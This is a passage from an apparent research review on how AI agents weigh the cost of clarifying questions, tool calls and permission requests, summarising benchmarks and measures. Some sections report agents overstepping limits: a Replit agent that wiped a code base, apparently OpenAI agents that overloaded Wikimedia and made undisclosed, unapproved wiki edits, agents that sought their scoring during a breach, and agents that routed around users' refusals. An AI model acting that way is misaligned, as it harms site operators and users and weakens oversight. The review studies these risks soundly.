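The researchers tested this on four tasks. In the first, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, and scores 1 if correct. The second works the same way with 15 diseases, and a correct answer scores 10. In the third, the agent predicts which of three flights a user will prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shops online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". The table gives GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting 0.05 per question. The first row is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

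| | Never ask | Best fixed number of questions | Best confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diseases | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method equalled or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The alternatives had an advantage in these comparisons, because the researchers picked the best settings for them after seeing the scores.

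Two examples show how the stakes affect when an agent using a value-of-information rule stops asking questions. In a medical case, the agent asked the patient 13 questions and made the right diagnosis. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have stopped after nine and made the wrong one. In an animal guessing game, the agent stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly with 55% confidence, while the threshold would have required 17 questions.

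The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. On the animal and disease tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 at a penalty of 0.20 per question, whereas an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, an agent following the rule would not have a negative expected score, so the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

GPT-4.1's overestimates of a question's value may have helped it at lower prices. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question can raise the chance of a correct guess only from 1% to 2%. Its value one step ahead is 0.01, so an agent that calculated this value accurately would never start asking at a price of 0.05. Yet seven good questions are enough to identify the animal, and they cost only 0.35 in total. GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions on average. In the animal game above, it valued a question at 0.26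 when its confidence in its best guess was only 5%. Its inflated estimates offset the short-sightedness of looking one step ahead, but a model with more accurate estimates might lose that benefit.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes the cheapest way to learn what a user wants is to do something and see whether the user objects. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes this option. It compares two values:

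- asking: the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer;
- acting: the expected value of acting now, plus the value of a second attempt after a correction, minus the cost of correcting.

REVOIR asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value than acting first and letting the user correct mistakes. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the right action is worth 1. The burden on the user lowers that value by 0.1 for a question and by 0.2 for a correction. If the first action is final, the expected value is 0.70 for acting on the likelier reading and 0.90 for asking, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct a mistake, the expected value of acting first is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the agent should act. This reasoning fails when the action can't be undone. Nguyen-Hien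 and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an agent made by Replit that wiped a company's code base during a test run.

The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that chooses questions by expected information gain, a measure they criticize for ignoring the task's reward. On ambiguous factual questions where the first answer was final, GPT-5.4-mini was about as accurate with this version as with REVOIR, or slightly more so. But information gain and a related method, which asks until uncertainty falls below a threshold, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR was more accurate. These tests didn't penalize a message until it passed a word limit. REVOIR therefore asked fewer questions largely because it recognized which ones would hardly improve the answer, which an agent can't learn from a penalty alone.

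REVOIR also did well at planning household tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". Without any examples, it satisfied about half of the preferences, about the same share as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask.

Raising the reasoning effort of models without REVOIR did not give them the same judgement. They generally asked fewer questions, and their answers improved little or not at all. They seem to have used the extra effort to work on the answer without considering whether they had understood the question.

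### Policies that take the price as an input

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to respond to a stated price. One copy of Gemma 2 9B plays a user with an ambiguous question, and another plays the assistant. The assistant can answer directly, answer several readings at once or first ask one clarifying question. Its reward is

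R = accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt states α and β, which vary from one conversation to the next. A voice assistant in a car might have a high β, because long answers are hard to listen to.

For each question and pair of prices, the researchers find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all readings of the question. They then train the model on the best conversations that follow this sequence. Averaging over the readings keeps one lucky guess from teaching the model to guess.

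The table shows how often each model asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, most of them ambiguous:

| Price of a question (α) | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

As the price of asking rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, while the trained model asked less and adjusted smoothly even to prices it had not seen in training. The untrained Gemma already varied between asking and answering, unlike the file-reading agent of Ding and colleagues, so training had both behaviours to compare.

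The average rates don't show how often the model made wrong decisions. When raising α, the penalty for asking, from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked, the trained model made the right change in only 45% of cases. On a second dataset of questions about financial documents, it did so in 62%. A higher penalty therefore reduced the number of questions more reliably than it removed the ones that should have been dropped.

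All three projects assume a penalty for the user's effort rather than measuring that effort. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question in a row probably annoys a user more than the first. They acknowledge that measuring the real burden is an open problem. The experiments also used language models as simulated users, which don't get tired.

### One agent's question, another's search

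A question can also create work for whoever has to find the answer. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, study this with three copies of one model. One copy has no tools and passes a question to two helpers. The first helper can search Wikipedia and the second a database of medical research. Each helper either searches or answers from memory, and marks its answer as confident or uncertain. All three copies share one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty δ for every search, with no penalty for asking.

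The shared reward discourages a helper from searching a source that is wrong for the question. Suppose the right source gives a correct answer 80% of the time, the wrong one 35% and memory 30%. If only the helper with the right source searches and sounds confident, the asker takes its answer and is right 80% of the time. If both search and both sound confident, the asker has to pick at random and is right 57.5% of the time, so the second search would hurt the group even if searching carried no penalty.

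When each helper was tested alone after training, the medical helper searched on 23% of biomedical questions instead of 98%, and its score fell only from 57.7 to 56.8 out of 100. On EntityQuestions, a dataset about obscure people and places that the model had not trained on, the Wikipedia helper searched on 36% of questions instead of 99%, and its score fell further, from 52.1 to 43.4. The penalty for searching had trained it to answer from memory even on questions where its memory was poor.

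### Requests for permission

A clarifying question gives an agent information, but a request for permission also gives a person the chance to stop the agent. The value-of-information rule doesn't account for this second purpose. An agent following the rule predicts whether the user would give permission, and asks only when a refusal is likely enough to matter.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a set of files, and the penalty is 1,000 for a mistaken deletion and 1 for asking the user first. The agent should ask if the chance that the user would refuse is above 0.1%. If the true chance is 0.5% but the agent believes it is 0.05%, it will delete the files without asking. The penalty for asking thus stops the agent from asking when it has misjudged what the user wants, which is when the user most needs to be asked.

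None of these experiments penalized an agent for requesting permission, so there is only indirect evidence that a penalty would suppress necessary requests. Berant and colleagues' model often failed to drop the right questions when the penalty for asking rose. Penalties on tool calls have sometimes made a model stop calling tools altogether, even on tasks where it needed them.

There is more direct evidence that too many requests wear people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

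*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 which found that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent forms without weighing them.

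Fatigue also lowers the benefit of each request, because a request can prevent harm only if somebody reads it. Suppose a person reads 90% of requests when there are five a day, but only 10% when there are 100. If the five riskiest of those 100 requests include 80% of the harmful actions, showing only those five would let the person catch 72% of the harmful actions, while showing all 100 would let them catch 10%.

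### Leaving permission outside the charge

One possible compromise is to penalize ordinary questions but exempt requests for permission and safety checks. This would remove the agent's incentive to skip them to avoid a penalty, but it has three weaknesses.

First, a request that is exempt from any penalty can still reduce the agent's reward, because the user may refuse it. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time if it acts immediately, and the user refuses one request in ten. If the reward depends only on completing the task, and a refusal leaves the task incomplete, asking first lowers the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.81.

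Second, an agent that is penalized for asking questions but not for requesting permission has an incentive to rephrase its questions as permission requests. For example, it can ask "May I book the 14th?" instead of "Which date do you want?" Third, without a penalty on permission requests, nothing in the agent's training limits the fatigue they cause users.

All three problems are smaller if the agent doesn't decide when permission is necessary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a separate gate that sorts every action by whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do. The gate blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The agent can't gain anything by skipping a request for permission, and the designer controls how many prompts people see.

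Developers have already reduced prompts in similar ways. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, shows 84% fewer prompts when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. This is safe only if the sandbox has the right boundaries. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that some coding agents now combine reusable permission rules with automated reviewers, but that these reviewers have missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

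A gate that checks actions one at a time can also miss harmful ones because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Reading a customer list and sending an email may both be harmless, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that went beyond what the practitioners had asked for while staying within their permissions. Agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses a request, which may defeat the purpose of the refusal.

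The exemption therefore makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, as long as something other than the agent identifies them. Even a gate that makes some errors is safer than an agent that weighs the user's veto against a penalty. Ordinary clarifying questions should carry a penalty, because an agent that asks about everything contributes to the fatigue that makes people stop reading the questions.

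Safety checks that run automatically, such as a security scan before a release, are a simpler case. They use computing time but nobody's attention, so running too many does less harm than skipping one. To protect against rare disasters without encouraging redundant scans, a developer can require one scan per release and penalize the agent for any repeats.

### Load on public websites

In The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, attributed 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots. In a presentation to the IETF, an internet standards body, it explained why bot traffic is so expensive. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in caching centres around the world. Bots also request obscure pages, so their requests more often have to go to a main data centre.

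Wikimedia attributed the growth in its image traffic largely to programs that collect pictures for training AI models, so most of this load did not come from agents looking something up. But searches by agents are growing quickly. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarizes a report by the security company Human Security, which found that AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Crawlers gathering training data made up 68% of that traffic. The other 32% came from programs gathering data for immediate use, whose traffic had grown sevenfold.

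In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents it believed OpenAI had operated had made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, a free tool for searching a database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) links this traffic to a partial outage in May, during which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia said only that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

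A fixed penalty per query doesn't reflect the load on websites well. An extra request has almost no effect when a website's servers have spare capacity, but it can delay everyone else's requests when they are nearly full. A single agent can't see how many others are querying the same site. A limit on the combined request rate of all of a developer's agents would work better, because the developer can count their requests. Training on stored search results puts no load on websites, but it gives the agent no experience with servers that slow down or refuse requests.

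### Private data and live systems

An agent looking for the date of a hotel booking could search a mailbox for the confirmation or read every message. Either would find the date, and reading everything might cost the operator only a few cents more, but it would also expose medical letters, family arguments and messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Under Good's theorem, extra information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, so the theorem gives the agent no reason to hold back, even though reading everything harms the people the messages are about.

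Asking users questions raises the same issue. Dong and colleagues note that resolving an ambiguity may mean asking for symptoms or other sensitive details, and they call for agents to collect as little as possible. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can sometimes complete a task another way after a user denies them access to sensitive information, so a refusal can show that the agent didn't need the data. A developer could therefore penalize the agent more for accessing sensitive records than public ones, or withhold sensitive records until the agent has tried the task without them.

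Queries can also leak information. Fortune (2026) reports that agents that independent researchers linked to the same OpenAI activity requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' searches for FBI crime data and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

Some queries change the system they are meant to examine. Wikimedia found that the OpenAI agents had also edited its wikis. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all of these edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. The direct damage was small, but Wikimedia allows bots to edit only after they disclose themselves and volunteers approve them. Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that the agents neither disclosed themselves nor obtained approval. In some of the edits, the agents also tried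 to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites.

These incidents don't show that free queries in training caused the behaviour. The evaluator METR found in August 2026 that agents involved in a security breach were mainly trying to find out how they were being scored.

The cost of a test on a live system should include the damage it may do. If a trial run has a 1% chance of corrupting records worth 500, its expected damage is 5, even if the computing costs almost nothing. A run on a copy of the records might cost 0.2 and give nearly the same information. An agent trained only in environments that reset after every attempt has never been penalized for choosing the riskier test.

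## Measuring whether an agent buys the right information

An agent that is penalized for each query in training may still make the wrong queries once deployed. Neither its accuracy nor the number of queries it makes is enough to show this.

### Equal counts, different choices

In an invented test of 100 questions, agents may search up to ten times per question. They can answer 50 questions from memory, need one search each for another 30, and get the last 20 wrong whether or not they search. Agents A and B both make 30 searches. A searches once for each of the 30 questions that need it. B searches for 15 questions it could answer from memory, ten it would get wrong anyway, and only five that need a search. The table adds two simple policies for comparison.

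| | Never search | Agent A | Agent B | Always search once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Searches | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Right answers per search | undefined | 2.67 | 1.83 | 0.80 |
| Tokens per right answer | 600 | 713 | 1,036 | 1,500 |
| Area dominated | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Agreement with the best policy | 70% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Loss at a price of 0.1 per search | 27 | 0 | 25 | 7 |
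| Loss at a price of 0.5 per search | 15 | 0 | 25 | 35 |

Neither the number of searches nor the number of right answers is enough on its own to tell these agents apart. A and B searched equally often, but A's searches added 30 right answers and B's added five. The agent that always searches got as many right answers as A, but 70 of its searches changed nothing.

Plotting accuracy against number of searches, with one point for each agent or setting, avoids both mistakes. The graph shows that A is at least as accurate as B and the agent that always searches, and makes no more searches than either, so there is no reason to prefer them to A. Whether A is better than never searching depends on the price of a search, which the graph doesn't show. The graph also doesn't show how an agent reached its point. An agent that made six searches on each of five questions that needed only one would have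 the same 30 searches and 55 right answers as B, even though it needs to learn when to stop searching and B needs to learn which questions to search for.

### Ratios and areas

Researchers often combine accuracy and tool use into one number. Tool productivity, in its simplest form, is the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. It rises without limit as the number of calls approaches zero. An agent that answered 50 questions correctly from memory and one more with a single search would score 51, compared with 2.67 for A. Fang and Sun report that on AIME 2024 their method was more than 3.6 times as productive as OTC. A gain like this can come from more right answers, fewer calls or both, so it means little without the accuracy figures.

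Xie and colleagues use tokens per correct response, which includes the text as well as the searches. The cost of a question is

g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. The measure divides the total cost of all questions, including those the model got wrong, by the number of correct responses. In the invented test, each question takes 200 written and 400 input tokens, and each search adds 100 written and 1,200 input tokens. A question therefore costs 300 and a search adds 900.

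On this measure, never searching beats A, using 600 tokens per right answer to A's 713. But A's 30 additional right answers took 900 tokens each, and anyone willing to use more than that for another right answer should prefer A. The measure is an average, whereas the decision to search depends on how many tokens the next right answer would take. It is more useful for spotting extremes, such as a version of o4-mini built for long research that used about 38,900 tokens per right answer, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

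*CARE-PO* multiplies accuracy by the unused share of the call limit:

area = success rate × (1 − average calls / cap).

On a graph of success against calls, this is the area of the rectangle between the agent's point and the worst corner, where an agent uses every allowed call and solves nothing. A lower cap on calls therefore makes each call reduce the area by more. If the invented test allowed two searches per question instead of ten, the area for the agent that always searches would fall from 0.72 to 0.40, below the 0.50 for the agent that never searches, even though neither agent had changed its behaviour.

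In the area measure, saving one call counts as much as raising the success rate by its current value divided by (cap − average calls). For the 9B model at low effort, *CARE-PO* calculates this as 2.4 percentage points. A user may well weigh the two differently. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the OTC version of this model has a larger area than the untrained one (0.627 against 0.544), even though its success rate is 5.2 points lower. For this reason, *CARE-PO* bases its main conclusions on success and calls separately.

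### Loss compared with the best policy

Another approach is to compare the agent's decisions with the best policy's. If a right answer is worth 1, the best policy in the invented test searches on the same 30 questions as A at any price below 1. Agreement is the share of questions on which the agent makes the same choice as this policy. Loss, or regret, is how much less net value the agent achieves than the policy does.

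Agreement and loss can rank agents in opposite orders. Never searching agrees with the best policy on 70% of questions, and always searching agrees on 30%. But at a price of 0.1 per search, never searching loses 27 per 100 questions and always searching loses 7. This is because a needless search loses 0.1 and a missed one loses 0.9, while agreement counts each as one error. At a price of 0.5, never searching has the smaller loss. Loss better reflects how much an agent's mistakes matter, but calculating it requires a price for each query, a value for a right answer and a policy to compare with.

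*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to clarifying questions. In its benchmark, RegretBench, each ambiguous request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user intends one of them. An assistant scores 1 for identifying the right meaning, minus deductions for the text it writes and for errors such as asking again once the meaning is clear. A reference planner works under the same rules, and the assistant's regret is the difference between their scores.

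GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning about equally often, in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations, but GPT-4.1's regret was 0.337 and Llama's was 0.557. Llama averaged 2.1 turns to GPT-4.1's 1.2 and incurred more than six times the penalties. Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's gain over answering immediately. On that scale, where 1 is no better than answering immediately, GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 and Llama 0.97. In the invented test, agent B would score 0.93 at a price of 0.1.

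Regret still depends on the designer's prices. K2-Think V2 was right in 74% of conversations but had a regret of 5.23, because the charge for its long output came to 4.58 per conversation, several times the value of a right answer. Its regret would be much lower if text were charged at a lower rate. The planner is only a reference, because it chooses from a fixed list of question types and a real assistant might think of a better question.

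### Facts with a known value

An agent can do badly because it asked the wrong questions or because it used the answers poorly, and its total loss doesn't show which. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by giving every missing fact a value before the test begins. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. The agent receives incomplete records, and a human or simulated operator knows several facts that the records omit.

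An optimization program calculates the value of each fact h as

Δ_h = min_x max{loss of plan x without h, loss of plan x with h}.

This is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan if it doesn't know whether the fact holds. Unlike the value of information, it is based on the worst case instead of the average, so it needs no probabilities. If one plan is best either way, this measure is zero. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so learning it has a value of zero. Learning the true price of maltose, which does change the best blend, has a value of 0.093.

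A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. In a transport task, one vehicle's early return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other missing facts. A limit on passengers' ride times is worth nothing by itself and 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. Several benchmarks label each query as necessary or unnecessary, which doesn't capture this dependence.

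Many of the valuable facts are paired with a similar fact about another object that does not affect the best plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98% of tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when they received every fact at the start. The best model's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. It could evidently plan well, so most of its loss came from not getting the facts it needed.

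Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately because the agent learns from a rejection that it has missed something. Models that had asked very different questions produced similar plans after revision, so scoring only the final plans would have hidden the difference.

### CostBench: finding the cheapest plan

*CostBench* tests whether an agent can find the cheapest way to do work it can't skip. Its tasks are travel decisions, such as choosing a hotel or a restaurant. In the main version, each task takes five steps: identifying the user's preferences, searching for candidates, filtering them twice and selecting one. A basic tool performs one step, and its price is drawn at random between 15 and 25 for each task. A composite tool performs several consecutive steps and costs the sum of the basic tools' prices for those steps, plus or minus a small random amount.

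The agent sees all the prices. Qian and colleagues remove the tool that would do everything in one call, which leaves 15 ways to divide five steps among the tools and 127 ways to divide eight. They treat each set of results obtained so far as a point and each tool as a priced link between points, then find the cheapest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. An exact match means the agent made the same calls as this route. The cost gap is how much the agent overspent.

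| | Exact match, 5 steps | Cost gap, 5 steps | Exact match, 8 steps | Cost gap, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 0.06 | 74.8% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 0.31 | 35.2% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 0.11 | 6.3% | 0.53 |
| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 0.27 | 3.4% | 0.52 |

The greedy rule always picks the tool with the lowest price per step. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the cheapest plan in 59.8% of five-step tasks and GPT-4o in 13.7%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

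The greedy rule missed the cheapest plan nine times out of ten, but it overspent by only roughly 0.3%, since a five-step plan costs about 100. Many plans cost almost the same because the random amounts added to composite tools are small, typically 0.1 for each basic tool before scaling for length. When Qian and colleagues increased these amounts, the models matched the cheapest plan more often, which suggests that the models had been missing differences too small to matter much.

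On eight-step tasks, Gemini matched the cheapest plan less than half as often as GPT-5 but overspent less. GPT-5 sometimes repeated calls or continued after finishing. Without runs with these errors, the cost gap would have been 0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Gemini. The cost gap leaves out failed calls and unfinished tasks. This isolates planning ability but understates how much a model such as GPT-4o spends, since it made invalid calls 20% of the time.

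In a second version, conditions can change during the task. The agent gets a message when a tool stops working or the user's preferences change, but not when prices change or some composite tools disappear. After each change, the benchmark recalculates the cheapest route from the point the agent has reached.

Price changes lowered performance the most. GPT-5's exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40, and in the hardest version GPT-5 matched only 34.9% of the cheapest plans. A broken tool altered the cheapest route more than a price change did but lowered performance less, probably because the agent must notice a price change for itself before it can adjust its plan.

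Every task in *CostBench* requires all its steps, so an agent never has to decide whether it needs a piece of information at all.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

An AI researcher gathers information through experiments that take a lot of computing, and the value of each depends on what earlier ones found. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model being tested only designs the experiments and interprets the results. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

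Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the model and the best expert each needed to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing for a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

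| | Experiments proposed per attempt | Compute multiplier | Final result relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempts | 48.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 22.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 and o1 are a real counterpart to agents A and B. They proposed almost the same number of experiments, but Opus 5.5 was about 33 times as efficient. Older models such as o1 often spent their remaining hours adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

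The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ greatly between tasks, and the model refused one of the eight. However, the comparison favors the experts, because the model's multiplier averages over several attempts while the expert baseline uses only the best one. The trend across 20 models is more certain than any single score. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

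Part of the skill is knowing to skip experiments whose results the researcher can already predict, since they have no value. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models closed half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

The models also skipped some experiments they needed. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was worse at telling real improvements from luck.

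### Does overuse fade with capability?

*TasteVal* is good evidence that stronger models choose better experiments, but it provides little evidence about when they stop. Each attempt continues until the time or computing budget runs out, and using less computing doesn't improve the score. A model could therefore have an excellent multiplier and still run experiments long after they stopped being worth the computing they used. The tasks also give fast, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

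*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) is consistent with *TasteVal*. It found that the strongest agents reasoned longer before acting and made fewer tool calls, over 70% of which succeeded. But a call counted as successful if it ran correctly, whether or not it was useful.

Other evidence suggests the problem persists in more capable models. *CARE-PO* found removable calls at similar rates in a 9B and a 27B model. GPT-5.5 chose its searches no better than chance in Wu and colleagues' test, and the frontier models in Ask2Decide could barely tell useful facts from useless ones. Choosing well in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee choosing well in another. More capable agents seem to choose better experiments when feedback is clear, but there is no comparable evidence that they are better at stopping when a query costs more than it is worth.

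### A test protocol

A fuller test of an agent's queries would have five parts, each of which existing benchmarks cover to some extent.

| Part | What a good agent does | Existing coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks at several prices | drops a query once its price exceeds its value | Ding and colleagues' file-reading tasks |
| Tasks where no query helps | answers or abstains without querying | Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions; the twin facts in Ask2Decide |
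| Tasks where one query is essential | makes that query | QuestBench; some facts in Ask2Decide |
| Repeated and irrelevant queries | avoids those that can't change its decision | *CostBench*; RegretBench; the diagnosis in *CARE-PO* |
| Unannounced price changes | notices the change and adjusts | *CostBench* |

Tang and colleagues describe QuestBench, which tests whether a model can identify the question it must ask to solve an incomplete problem. SDBench assigns realistic prices to medical tests but uses a single price list.

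The prices should include some below the query's value and some above it. If a query raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, it is worth 0.2, and suitable prices would be 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent should make the query only at the first three. An agent that always queries would choose correctly at those three prices but lose 0.05 and 0.30 at the other two. Using the same tasks at every price ensures that differences in difficulty can't explain a change in behaviour.

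**Useless and essential queries.** A test should include both kinds of task, because an agent could do perfectly on either kind alone by never querying or always querying. A simple measure of selection is the percentage of essential queries the agent makes minus the percentage of useless queries it makes. In the invented test, A scores 100 points, while always querying and never querying both score zero. B scores −19, because it searched for 17% of the questions that needed it and 36% of the others. The two kinds of task should also look alike. Xie and colleagues matched their answerable and unanswerable questions by length and similarity of meaning, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by superficial features.

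An evaluation should include some tasks that become impossible only after the agent has started. *BAGEN* (2026) lets a model declare a task impossible and measures how many tokens this saves on failed attempts. It also counts false aborts, where the model gives up on a task it could have completed, because an agent that gave up on every task would save the most tokens.

Penalizing every repeated query would be a mistake. Rereading an unchanged file is useless, but repeating a noisy experiment can be worthwhile, as it was for the experts in *TasteVal*. The test therefore needs to include both kinds of repeat, along with tools irrelevant to the task.

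Simulated users can make an agent that asks people questions look better than it is. In Ask2Decide, after the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated user left it out in only 7%. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to match 79 sessions with people, and other tests could do the same.

When the price of a query changes, the new price should appear in the bill for each query, without a separate warning, so that an attentive agent can notice it. Running the same tasks with a warning would show whether an agent that fails to adjust has missed the change or doesn't know how to respond to it. *CostBench* announces some other changes but never a price change, so it doesn't allow this comparison.
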